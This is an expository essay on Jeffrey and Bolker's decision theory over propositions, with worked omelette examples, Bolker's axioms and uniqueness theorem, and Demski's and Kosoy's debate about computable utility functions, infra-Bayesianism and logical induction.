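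## Jeffrey and Bolker: preferences over propositions

Savage's agent has beliefs about events but ranks acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey proposed that beliefs and preferences should both be about propositions. His agent assigns a probability to each of "I break the egg into the bowl", "the egg is rotten" and "I have a six-egg omelette", and ranks them in a single preference ordering. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

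Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms for Jeffrey's theory. His *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) stated a representation theorem for it, based on mathematics from his earlier paper *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966).

### An algebra of propositions

The propositions form a Boolean algebra, which means that the collection contains "not A" whenever it contains A, and "A or B" whenever it contains both A and B. It therefore also contains "A and B", which is equivalent to "not (not A or not B)". The algebra includes a proposition T that is certain to be true, such as "the egg is good or it isn't", and one that is impossible. The agent ranks every proposition except the impossible one.

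In the omelette example, three acts and two conditions of the egg make six combinations. Each proposition corresponds to the set of combinations in which it is true, so there are 2⁶ = 64 propositions. The cook ranks 63 of them, all except the one that is true in no combination. "I break the egg into the bowl" is true in two combinations, and "the egg is rotten" is true in three. The algebra also contains odder propositions, such as "either I use the bowl and the egg is good, or I throw it away and it's rotten".

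### Desirability

Each proposition has a desirability, D. If A and B can't both be true, then

D(A or B) = [P(A) · D(A) + P(B) · D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that the proposition is true. Jeffrey and Bolker suggested reading a preference for A over B as a preference for the news that A is true over the news that B is true. A proposition is good news if it ranks above the tautology T and bad news if it ranks below T.

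To apply the formula, the cook needs a probability for each of the six combinations. Suppose he assigns probability 0.5 to using the bowl, 0.25 to using the saucer and 0.25 to throwing the egg away. He thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9, whichever he does.

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| I use the bowl | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| I use the saucer | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| I throw the egg away | 0.25 | 0.655 |
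| I use the bowl or the saucer | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The egg is good | 0.9 | 0.8875 |
| The egg is rotten | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| T | 1 | 0.83125 |

The three acts have the same values as before, because the egg has the same chance of being good whichever he chooses. The desirability of "I use the bowl or the saucer" is

(0.5 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.87) / 0.75 = 0.89.

It is closer to 0.90 than to 0.87 because the cook thinks he is twice as likely to use the bowl.

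The egg's condition now has a desirability too, although the cook can't choose it. How bad it would be to learn that the egg is rotten depends on what he expects to do with it. If he were almost sure to throw the egg away, he would rather learn that it is rotten, because throwing away a good egg is a waste. The desirability would then be about 0.7 for a rotten egg and about 0.65 for a good one.

"Or" works differently from the gambles in earlier theories. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that propositions keep their own probabilities when we join them, whereas a gamble attaches outcomes to states or probabilities of the theorist's choosing. Consider Savage's act "use the bowl if the egg is good, and throw it away if it's rotten", which had an expected utility of 0.97. The nearest proposition in the algebra is the odd one about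 the bowl and a good egg. Its two parts have probabilities 0.45 and 0.025, so its desirability is

(0.45 × 1 + 0.025 × 0.7) / 0.475 ≈ 0.98.

The cook thinks he is more likely to use the bowl than to throw the egg away, so the first part gets more weight than Savage's act would give it. The proposition describes how his morning might turn out given what he believes, rather than a plan that requires him to know the egg's condition in advance.

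For the same reason, he never has to imagine making a six-egg omelette with a rotten egg. "I have a six-egg omelette" is true in two combinations, both with a good egg, and its desirability is about 0.97. According to Broome, Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that agents can keep their actual beliefs about what causes what.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

Jeffrey's agent must have probabilities for its own acts, unlike Savage's. These probabilities affect the desirability of "I use the bowl or the saucer" and of "the egg is rotten", but not how the agent ranks its acts, because the desirability of "I use the bowl" depends only on what is likely given that the cook uses it.

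Some philosophers deny that an agent can have such probabilities while it is deciding. A common argument is that if someone offers the cook good odds that he will use the bowl, he can take the bet, use the bowl and collect his winnings, so the odds he accepts don't measure what he believed beforehand. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, argues that agents can have degrees of belief about acts they are still considering. The betting argument shows only that bets measure these beliefs poorly. A cook who has used the bowl on most mornings has good evidence about what he will do today.

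Fishburn, in a review of theories of subjective expected utility, raises another difficulty. The cook prefers the bowl to the saucer, and Bolker's axioms require "I use the bowl or the saucer" to rank strictly between "I use the bowl" and "I use the saucer". But the cook can use either and would pick the bowl, so that proposition seems no worse than "I use the bowl". Fishburn thinks the ranking strongly suggests that the agent chooses at random.

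The puzzle is less serious if the ranking is about news. A cook who hears that he will use one or the other might still pick up the saucer absent-mindedly, so hearing this is not the same as being free to choose between them. But then the ranking doesn't directly describe the cook's options. Fishburn's main objection to the Jeffrey-Bolker theory is that it is hard to tell which parts of it concern decisions, and he thinks Savage's theory is among the best available.

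### The axioms and the theorem

The agent's ranking must be complete and transitive, as before. Bolker adds three conditions:

- Averaging: if A and B can't both be true and A ≺ B, then A ≺ (A or B) ≺ B. If A ~ B, then "A or B" is exactly as good as each of them.
- Impartiality: suppose that no two of A, B and C can be true together, that A ~ B, that C is better or worse than both, and that (A or C) ~ (B or C). Then (A or E) ~ (B or E) for every E that rules out both A and B.
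- Continuity: suppose a sequence of propositions approaches A, either because each is more inclusive than the last and together they amount to A, or because each is more specific than the last and A is what they have in common. If A ranks strictly between two other propositions, then so do all the members of the sequence from some point on.

Averaging resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, but Broome points out that averaging is much weaker. Independence covers mixtures with every possible probability, while averaging covers only the one mixture given by the agent's beliefs.

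Impartiality is a test for equal probability. Suppose a cook's guest will bring bread, jam, fish or nothing. Bread and jam would be equally welcome, with a desirability of 0.9, and nothing has a desirability of 0.5. The cook gives bread a probability of 0.4, and jam and nothing 0.2 each. "Bread or nothing" then has a desirability of about 0.77, and "jam or nothing" has 0.70. The cook prefers "bread or nothing" because bread is more likely than jam and so raises the average more. If he were indifferent between these two propositions, bread and jam would have to be equally likely. The impartiality axiom would then require him to be indifferent between "bread or fish" and "jam or fish" too.

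Broome admits that this explanation is circular, because it uses the formula for desirability that the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's P4, which requires that an agent's preferences about which event to bet on not depend on the prize, has the same defect.

Bolker also assumes that the algebra is complete and atomless. "Complete" here means that for any set of propositions in the algebra, even an infinite one, the algebra also contains the proposition that at least one of them is true. "Atomless" means that every possible proposition has a more specific one that is also possible.

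Broome illustrates the second assumption with "a refreshing swim with friends", which Savage had given as an example of an outcome. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, and if she does, she may or may not drown. How much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Similarly, the cook's six-egg omelette might be burnt, and a burnt omelette might or might not set off the smoke alarm. In an atomless algebra, every proposition except the contradiction can be divided into more specific ones like this, so no proposition can serve as an outcome whose value doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

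Under these conditions, Bolker proved that there are a probability measure P and a signed measure v such that

A ≼ B exactly when v(A)/P(A) ≤ v(B)/P(B).

A signed measure is like a probability measure, except that it can be negative and needn't sum to 1. The desirability of A is v(A)/P(A), so v(A) is A's probability times its desirability. For the bowl, v is 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, and for the saucer it is 0.25 × 0.87 = 0.2175. Their sum is 0.6675, and dividing by the combined probability of 0.75 gives 0.89 again.

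The averaging axiom rules out propositions with probability 0. If B had probability 0, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, so it could not rank strictly between A and B. Bolker replied, as Broome reports, that an agent can leave such propositions out of the algebra. That is awkward if the cook wants to consider the exact weight of his egg, since each exact weight has probability 0 although one of them must be correct. In 1978, Jeffrey modified the axioms to allow propositions with probability 0 and gave them all the same desirability as T.

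### What the preferences leave open

Savage's theorem yields a unique probability measure if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Bolker's usually doesn't. Suppose the cook thinks a guest is as likely to come as not, and gives her coming a desirability of 1 and her staying away a desirability of −1. An observer could instead describe him like this:

| Proposition | P | D | Alternative P | Alternative D |
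|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guest comes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| The guest stays away | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the alternative account, the cook is more confident that she will come, would enjoy it less, and would mind her absence more. The products of probability and desirability are 0.5 and −0.5 in both accounts. The two accounts also rank more detailed propositions in the same order. Suppose that in the first account her staying away divides into two equally likely cases: she forgets (desirability −1.5) or she is ill (desirability −0.5). The alternative account gives these cases probabilities of 0.0625 and 0.1875 and desirabilities of −6 and −2/3, so her being ill still ranks above her forgetting.

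Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes all the alternatives. P′ and v′ represent the same preferences as P and v exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

v′ = av + bP and P′ = cv + dP,

where ad − bc > 0, c · v(T) + d = 1, and c · v(A) + d · P(A) > 0 for every possible A. The new desirabilities are

D′ = (aD + b)/(cD + d).

The three conditions preserve the ranking, make the probabilities sum to 1, and keep every probability above 0. In the guest example, a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5.

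This is easier to interpret if T has a desirability of 0 in both accounts. Then b = 0 and d = 1, so

P′(A) = P(A) · [1 + c · D(A)].

If c is positive, the alternative account raises the probability of propositions better than T and lowers the probability of those worse than T. Propositions as good as T keep their probabilities, so a fair coin stays fair if the cook doesn't care how it lands.

The omelette example shows that the effect can be large. We add endless tosses of such a coin to make the example's algebra atomless, and subtract 0.83125 from every desirability so that T has desirability 0. Then c can be anything between about −5.9 and 1.2. Beyond those limits, either a good egg in the bowl or a rotten one there would get a negative probability. As c varies within them, the probability that the egg is good goes from 0.6 to 0.96. An observer who knew how the cook ranked every proposition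 in the algebra would still not know whether the cook was almost sure the egg was good or had serious doubts about it.

Jeffrey and Bolker explained why their theory determines less about an agent's beliefs than Savage's does. Savage starts with more data because his agent ranks every assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the agent doesn't have to rank impossible acts, but its remaining preferences are weaker evidence of what it believes.

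### Ways to fix the probabilities

The probabilities are unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Since 1 + c · D(A) must be positive for every A, and D(A) can be arbitrarily large in either the positive or negative direction, c must be 0. Then P can't change, and D can change only in its unit and zero point, as in Savage's theory.

Savage's full theory excludes unlimited utilities, because they would allow the St Petersburg gamble, in which a prize worth 2 has probability 1/2, a prize worth 4 has probability 1/4, and so on, so that the expected utility is infinite. Broome observes that nobody can build this gamble in Jeffrey's framework, because nobody may choose the probabilities. Propositions can have desirabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit if the agent gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in which case they contribute only 2 to the average.

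But it is hard to say what makes a preference relation unlimited in this way. Having no best or worst proposition isn't enough. Jeffrey gave an exact condition, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque". An unlimited scale also doesn't show that the agent finds anything extraordinarily good, because a scale that lacks only one of the two limits can always be transformed into one that has both.

The other solutions use more information. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, James Joyce adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are. Richard Bradley proved in 1998 that the probabilities are also unique if the agent ranks conditionals, such as "if the egg is good, I'll use the bowl".

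Sometimes a single fact about the agent's beliefs is enough to single out one account. In the omelette example, the account with c = 1 says that the cook thinks his egg is good with probability 0.98 if he uses the bowl, but 0.89 if he throws it away. If we know that he thinks his choice tells him nothing about the egg, we can reject this account and every other except the original. Like Drèze's proposals for Aumann's husband, these solutions use evidence besides a ranking of the original options.

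### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) argues that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework suits an agent that regards itself as part of the physical world. It proposes two requirements for a model of such an agent. The first, richness, is that the model contains every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself. The second, austerity, is that the model contains only events the agent thinks are possible.

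Savage's framework gives the cook no probability for "I will use the bowl", and it requires an agent to rank acts that it thinks nobody could perform, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip. In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, propositions about the cook's acts are in the same algebra as propositions about the egg, so they have probabilities too, and the cook can leave out anything he considers impossible.

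A defender of Savage could add facts about the agent to the states, such as that the cook is in a hurry or that he usually uses the bowl. This provides some richness, but the states still can't include the present choice, because a state can't depend on what the agent chooses. Austerity is harder to achieve. Even Gaifman and Liu's version keeps acts that the cook could perform only by knowing the egg's condition in advance.

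The two requirements can also conflict. Once the cook is certain that he will use the bowl, "I use the saucer" has probability 0, and austerity removes it from the algebra. He can then no longer judge that the bowl is better than the saucer, which is presumably why he chose it. Jeffrey's 1978 version doesn't help, because it gives "I use the saucer" the same desirability as T, which is now 0.90, the same as the bowl's. So the cook can compare his options only while he is at least slightly unsure what he will do.

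Even an austere model, which leaves out what the agent thinks is impossible, as Herrmann and colleagues require, can have a very large ranking. With ten yes-or-no facts and three available acts, there are 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 combinations and therefore about 10⁹²⁵ propositions, compared with the 10⁷⁹⁷ acts in Savage's framework. A bounded agent could consider only a tiny fraction of them. Bolker's theorem requires an atomless algebra, which has infinitely many propositions, so the ranking must include many that the agent has never thought about.

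### Small worlds that fit together

The framework may still suit bounded agents, because they can evaluate a proposition without first evaluating everything that would make it true. Demski argues that an agent can easily handle a small world, such as Savage's omelette table, if it can value the outcomes. But it must also be able to add detail when the table turns out to be too simple, and to keep its tables for related decisions consistent. Demski thinks an account of how to do this would look very much like Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, in which the desirabilities of simple and detailed descriptions must agree.

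For example, the cook might give "I use the bowl" a desirability of 0.90 and then wonder whether his guest will come. This gives him two more specific propositions, "I use the bowl and she comes" and "I use the bowl and she doesn't". If the probability-weighted average of their desirabilities isn't 0.90, he has to revise something, possibly the original 0.90, which was only an estimate. Demski compares this to dynamic programming, which improves the estimated value of a position using the estimated values of the positions it could lead to.

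This also avoids the cook's mistake in his small world, where he valued a bet on the guest by the larger omelette's average advantage. In Jeffrey's framework, winning that bet makes the proposition "I have the larger omelette and the guest comes" true. That proposition has its own desirability, which reflects how much more a large omelette matters when he has company. The average applies to a different proposition, "I have the larger omelette".

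The cook still has to notice that he needs the more specific proposition, and keeping his desirabilities consistent takes a lot of work. Even the 63 propositions in the omelette example contain 301 pairs that can't both be true, and the formula for desirability must hold for each pair. An agent that calculates all its desirabilities from the six combinations satisfies these equations automatically, but it has to go through every possibility its algebra distinguishes. An agent that estimates propositions separately avoids this but will probably violate some of the equations. Demski's account also leaves open where the first estimates come from.

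### Whether there are still worlds

In an atomless algebra, no proposition settles the truth of all the others, because a more specific one always exists. Demski therefore says we need not assume that worlds exist. But Marshall Stone proved in 1936 that every Boolean algebra has the same structure as a collection of sets whose points behave much as worlds do. "Or" corresponds to the union of two sets, "and" to their overlap, and "not" to everything outside a set.

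Stone built each point as a set of propositions called an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter contains exactly one of A and "not A" for every A, contains "A and B" whenever it contains both A and B, and contains whatever follows from any of its members. It is therefore a complete and consistent description. Stone's theorem matches each proposition with the set of ultrafilters that contain it. The omelette example has six ultrafilters, one for each combination of an act and a condition of the egg. The ultrafilter for a rotten egg in the bowl contains the 32 propositions that are true in that case.

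It may be impossible to specify even one ultrafilter of a more complicated algebra. The cook can still specify one if each proposition he considers is about only the egg, his act and finitely many coin tosses. A story is then an act, a condition of the egg and an endless sequence of heads and tails, such as heads every time. But Bolker's algebra is complete, so it also contains propositions about infinitely many tosses at once. Mathematicians prove that it has ultrafilters by using a form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without providing a way to construct them.

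The points don't have definite utilities either. Fishburn notes that, under suitable conditions, there is a utility function u on points such that the desirability of any proposition is the average of u over the points where it is true. But each point has probability 0, so we could change the utility of one point, or of a thousand, without changing the desirability of any proposition. The preferences therefore determine how good "the egg is rotten" is without determining how good any particular world is.

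So a theorist who wants worlds can recover them, but the agent doesn't need to. The algebra is still infinite, though, and no bounded agent can store it. Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, found conditions that also cover finite algebras, such as the one with 64 propositions. He replaces averaging and impartiality with a condition called projectivity. Roughly, it excludes any finite pattern of preferences that would force a sum of products of desirability differences to be 0 even though no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive.

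A ranking of a finite algebra satisfies Domotor's conditions exactly when some probabilities and desirabilities fit it. Fishburn sees little intuitive appeal in projectivity, and the cook would find it hard to check his preferences against it. Preferences over a finite algebra also determine less about the probabilities and desirabilities, because Bolker's uniqueness theorem no longer applies. A finite algebra always has maximally specific propositions, such as "I use the bowl and the egg is rotten", which serve as its worlds, but it needs only as many of them as the agent finds useful to distinguish.

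### Changing one's mind by thinking

The commenter who defended von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach against Demski objected that Jeffrey's framework gives the agent a single probability distribution. The agent can compare only the distributions that result from learning that one proposition or another is true. But people also change their probabilities by thinking. Suppose the cook knows that he bought his eggs on 12 September, that today is 13 October and that eggs keep for four weeks. He feels fairly confident that his egg is good, then counts the days, gets 31 and becomes less confident without having observed anything new. "There are 31 days from 12 September to 13 October" is a truth of arithmetic, so in a Boolean algebra it is the same proposition as T, and the cook should have been certain of it all along.

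Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is more flexible here. Its agent ranks every lottery over the outcomes, so if the cook later associates a different lottery with the bowl, his ranking already covers it. In Jeffrey's framework, he needs a new ranking of propositions. Demski replied that this flexibility has a drawback, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent must compare countless distributions that it doesn't regard as real possibilities.

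Bolker's theorem describes the cook's preferences at a single time, so it allows his ranking to change later. Jeffrey proposed a rule for revising probabilities when an agent hasn't learned any proposition for certain. Suppose the cook holds his egg up to a dim light and, without being able to say what he saw, lowers his probability that it is good from 0.9 to 0.7. Under Jeffrey's rule, he keeps his conditional probabilities given a good egg and given a rotten one, and weights the two cases by 0.7 and 0.3. The bowl then has a desirability of 0.70, the saucer 0.81 and throwing the egg away 0.665, so he should use the saucer.

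The cook could apply the same rule after counting the days, but the rule wouldn't determine what his new probability should be or imply that he ought to have counted. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) attributes the underlying problem to Bayesian decision theory in general, which assumes that agents believe all logical truths, accept everything that follows from their attitudes, and have definite opinions about every relevant prospect. Demski hopes to relax the assumption about logic with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that the agent hasn't yet proved or refuted.

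### Evidence and causes

The same commenter was suspicious of the framework because it seemed to assume evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news. Broome explains the problem using a prisoner's dilemma between you and a twin who thinks very much like you. If you both act nicely, you get 5 each, and if you both act nastily, you get 1 each. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. You care only about your own payoff.

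Suppose the probability that your twin acts as you do is 0.9. Then

D(I act nicely) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5
D(I act nastily) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

Acting nicely is much better news, and it is still better news whenever the probability of a match is above 7/11. But your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and whatever she does, you get more by being nasty. According to Broome, most people therefore think that a self-interested player should be nasty, and that the formula wrongly treats evidence as causation. He thinks such cases are common. For example, someone deciding whether to join a union may take her own decision as evidence of what many similar workers will do, although it doesn't influence them.

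Broome replies that Jeffrey's theory can be correct about value even if it is wrong about decisions. If you learned that you were going to act nicely, you would have good reason to be pleased, since your twin would probably do the same. In that sense, acting nicely is better, and Savage's theory cannot express this. This reply supports the ranking of propositions, but the agent still needs a separate rule for choosing.

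Herrmann and colleagues also distinguish a framework for representing beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing acts. Evidential decision theory is one rule that an agent can use with Jeffrey's propositions. Causal decision theory, which tells the agent to consider only what its act would bring about, is another. Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, uses propositions too. His agent evaluates an act A by

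V(A) = Σ P(E supposing A) · D(A and E),

where the sum runs over the relevant possibilities E, and "P(E supposing A)" is the probability that E would be true if the agent did A. For evidential decision theory, we would use the ordinary conditional probability of E given A. In the twin's case, supposing that you act nastily doesn't change what she does. If you think she is equally likely to be nice or nasty, acting nicely is worth 2.5 and acting nastily is worth 4. The nasty act comes out ahead whatever probability you give to her being nice.

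This version needs information that isn't in Jeffrey's original algebra. The probabilities of propositions determine how likely the twin is to be nice given that you are, but not how likely she would be to be nice if you were. Bradley adds conditionals to the propositions to supply this information, and derives a form of causal decision theory. A Savage act then becomes a combination of conditionals, such as "if the egg is good I'll have a six-egg omelette, and if it's rotten I'll have none". Bradley shows that von Neumann's and Savage's theories are special cases that follow from particular assumptions about the objects of choice. An agent that doesn't need Savage's theorem can leave out conditionals it finds absurd, such as "if the egg is rotten, I'll have a good six-egg omelette made with it".

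## Expected values without a computable utility function

In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, an agent can value propositions without first valuing worlds. Abram Demski argued in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that such an agent might also be able to calculate every expected value it needs even if no program could calculate the utility of a world. He rejected a view he called reductive utility.

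### Reductive utility

The view combines three claims:

- A world is a possible physical configuration of the universe, such as a complete list of where every particle is at every time.
- A utility function assigns a number to each world, and these numbers represent the agent's preferences.
- A computer program could calculate this function.

Demski had encountered the view only in conversation and knew he might be attacking a straw man, but he thought people could easily come to assume it. They might reason that if a brain is a kind of computer, whatever it uses to make decisions must be computable. They might also reason that an agent that finds the best option by evaluating its utility function on each one must be able to compute that function.

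A commenter replied that people rarely evaluate what they are trying to achieve. A general can judge that a manoeuvre improves his chance of winning a war even if he cannot calculate that chance. Demski answered that the assumption is still natural. The Go program AlphaGo estimates the value of unfinished positions, but it learns those estimates from finished games, whose value it can calculate.

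Demski objects to the claim that worlds are physical because it starts from the universe instead of the agent. A cook has beliefs about eggs but may have none about quarks. Demski would let beliefs be about anything the agent can think about, which treats eggs and quarks alike, since the agent has to infer both from experience.

If the cook wants a good omelette, a utility function on physical configurations must also identify the omelette from a list of particle positions and evaluate whether it is good. Defining utility this way also rules out an agent that knows all the physical facts but is still unsure how good they are. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

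Demski later admitted that he had bundled several points together and set up a false dichotomy. For instance, someone could reject physical worlds and still insist on a computable utility function. Demski's argument against computability is separate and uses a simple example.

### The button

An agent can press a button on any day. Its utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does.

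We can write a history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. To calculate the utility, a program must take any history and any margin of error, print a number within that margin of the true utility, and stop.

Suppose some program could do this. Given a margin of 1 and the history of all zeros, it would have to print a number between −11 and −9 and stop. By then it would have read only finitely many digits, say the first million. Now we give it the same margin and a history in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,000,001. The program reads the same million zeros and prints the same answer, but the right answer is 10.

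By the same reasoning, a computable utility can't depend too heavily on the distant future. In the button example, no fixed number of days is enough to calculate the utility. But if a good breakfast is worth 1/2 on day 1, 1/4 on day 2, 1/8 on day 3 and so on, a program can calculate the total to within 1/1,024 from the first ten days.

Some of these preferences are ordinary, though a defender of reductive utility might want to exclude them because they lead to paradoxes. Someone who wants a species never to die out has a similar preference, because no finite record could show that the wish has come true.

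Demski's point is that the agent can have sensible expectations about the button anyway. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, and a probability of 1/2^(t+1) that it will press it on day t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. After n days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of 1/2^(n+1), compared with 1/2 for never. The probability of an eventual press is therefore

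(1/2^(n+1)) / (1/2^(n+1) + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ),

and the expected utility is 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10.

| Days without a press | Probability of an eventual press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

These values satisfy Jeffrey's formula. After one day without a press, the probability of a press on day 2 is 1/6. A press would bring the agent's expected utility to 10, and another day without one would bring it to −6. The weighted average is 10/6 − 6 × 5/6 = −3.33, which is the value in the table.

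Pressing the button is immediately worth 10, so this agent would press it on the first day. Demski uses the example only to show that an agent can update such preferences coherently. He took the button from the procrastination paradox, which the example doesn't resolve. In that paradox, an agent puts off pressing the button every day because it trusts itself to press it later.

### A random program

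Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, wrote a critical review of the post. She asked how often an agent can compute expected values when the utility function is uncomputable, and gave an example in which it can't.

In her example, someone chooses a computer program at random by tossing a fair coin for each digit of its code. A machine runs the program and presses the button on day n if the program halts at step n. We can calculate the probability that the machine presses the button on day n by trying all 2ⁿ possibilities for the first n digits, because a program can read at most n digits of its code in n steps. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This number is Chaitin's constant, or Ω, and no program can compute it.

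To see why, suppose we knew the first n binary digits of Ω. We could run every program side by side and add 1/2ᵏ to a running total whenever a program with k digits halted. We would stop when the total reached the number formed by the digits we knew. No program with n digits or fewer could halt after that, because it would add at least 1/2ⁿ and take the total above Ω. We would then know which programs of up to n digits halt. If we could do this for every n, we could tell whether any given program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do so.

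The expected utility is 20Ω − 10, so no program can compute it either. An agent can run more programs for longer and get a rising series of lower bounds, but it can never tell how close they are to the true value.

Kosoy's example shows that Demski's agent could compute its expected values because its beliefs were simple. Replacing worlds with propositions doesn't help an agent whose beliefs are about a process like Kosoy's.

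### Coarser descriptions

Another commenter thought that Demski had created the difficulty by describing worlds badly. If the agent cares only about whether it ever presses the button, its utility function has only two possible inputs, "pressed" and "not pressed", and is easy to compute. The hard part is finding the probability of "pressed", which the Jeffrey-Bolker framework also needs.

Demski replied that an agent can observe only whether it has pressed the button so far, so its beliefs need a more detailed description. The commenter saw no reason for utility to need the same detail as belief. Demski thought this was already close to Jeffrey's view, because the agent would assign a value to "pressed" without going through the worlds in which it is true.

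We could instead make utility computable by adding a digit to the start of each history, 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it doesn't. A program could then read the utility from that digit. But Demski pointed out that the new code also contains a string that describes no history, a 1 followed by endless zeros. No program could detect that this string is invalid by reading finitely many digits.

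The commenter also argued that a real agent would run out of storage long before computability mattered, so it would have to forget most days and keep a summary. Demski agreed that such an agent couldn't use either approach as it stands, since both involve infinitely large representations, but he still thought that short propositions suited it better than complete worlds. He conceded that his post had shown only that one particular view that includes utility functions has a plausible alternative.

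The commenter is right about the utility function, because the button's utility is uncomputable only if we describe the world day by day. But a two-row table of utilities doesn't make the expected utility in Kosoy's example any easier to compute, because the probability of "pressed" is still Ω.

### When the agent's physics changes

Kosoy agreed with Demski that utility shouldn't be a function of microscopic physics. An agent doesn't start out knowing physics, and it may have to revise its beliefs about it. If its utility function takes lists of particle positions as input, the agent no longer knows what it wants once it discovers that the universe consists of fields. Researchers call this an ontological crisis.

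In her view, the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent expresses propositions and how their desirabilities change when the agent observes something. It would also have to include a proof of something useful about agents that follow these rules.

Kosoy would keep the utility function and define it on the agent's own high-level description of the world. For example, the cook has utilities for omelettes. If he learns that bacteria make eggs rot, he has a more detailed account of how eggs go bad and can better predict which ones will, but his utilities for omelettes stay the same.

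Infra-Bayesian physicalism develops this idea mathematically. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose the cook knows only that the probability of a good egg is between 0.8 and 0.95. The lowest expected utility is 0.80 for the bowl and 0.84 for the saucer, so he uses the saucer. An agent can use such sets to leave open the microscopic details that its high-level description doesn't cover.

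Demski worried that this would make the agent so cautious that it might avoid every unusual scientific experiment in case one of them destroyed the world. Kosoy replied that the agent also assigns probabilities to more detailed theories, which narrow the set of distributions, so it isn't completely ignorant of microscopic physics. Demski accepted this answer. Kosoy acknowledges that the theory has drawbacks, chiefly its monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that fewer computations take place.

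Demski also doubted that a single high-level description could capture human values. He imagined someone trying to reconcile the outlook of classical economics with that of a hippie. The two outlooks are largely about different things, so the person can't just average them and has to do some philosophy to combine them. Demski thought this work might never end in a function on a fixed set of things. Kosoy didn't expect a theory of rational agents to explain this process. She regarded human preferences as only partly coherent, and would have an AI learn how they change instead of deriving the changes from principles of rationality.

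### When there is no best day

Kosoy also objected that preferences like the one about the button can leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose that pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, and never pressing it is still worth −10. Day 1 is worth 9, day 2 is worth 9.5 and day 10 is worth 9.9. Whichever day the agent chooses, the next day would have been better, but never pressing the button is the worst choice. A computable utility function on these histories can't cause this problem, because it always has a maximum.

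Demski replied that the agent can aim for a small loss instead of a perfect choice. If it presses the button on day 100, it gets at most 0.01 less than it could have achieved any other way. He admitted that limits on loss are harder to establish for utilities than for beliefs. He wanted the theory to allow as many coherent preferences as possible, so that it wouldn't rule out some that people have. He suspected that allowing this range would eventually help prove results about learning, but he had done nothing to confirm it.

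### Prices for sentences

For the rule of updating that Kosoy asked for, Demski looked to logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Logical Induction*.

Suppose a prankster has replaced the cook's sixth egg. The new egg is rotten if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, and good otherwise. Arithmetic determines the digit, so standard probability theory requires the cook to be certain of it, just as it did with the number of days since he bought his eggs. But if he hasn't calculated the digit, it seems more sensible for him to give a 7 a probability of 0.1. He then gives the egg a probability of 0.9 of being good, as in the original example.

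Logical induction treats such probabilities as prices in a market. It has four parts:

- Proofs. Each day, a slow process adds finitely many sentences to a list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- Prices. Each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.1.
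- Traders. A trader is a program that places orders to buy and sell shares, based on the day and the prices so far. It must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.
- Exploitation. Each day, we value the trader's cash and shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes the listed theorems true. The trader exploits the prices if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit as the days go by.

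A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. For example, an agent that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents is not a logical inductor, because a trader can buy one share a day and, once the proof is on the list, gain 50 cents a day, so its total profit grows without limit.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares in each for $5. Once the theorem is on the list, every permitted assignment makes at least one of A and B true, so the twenty shares together are worth at least $10.

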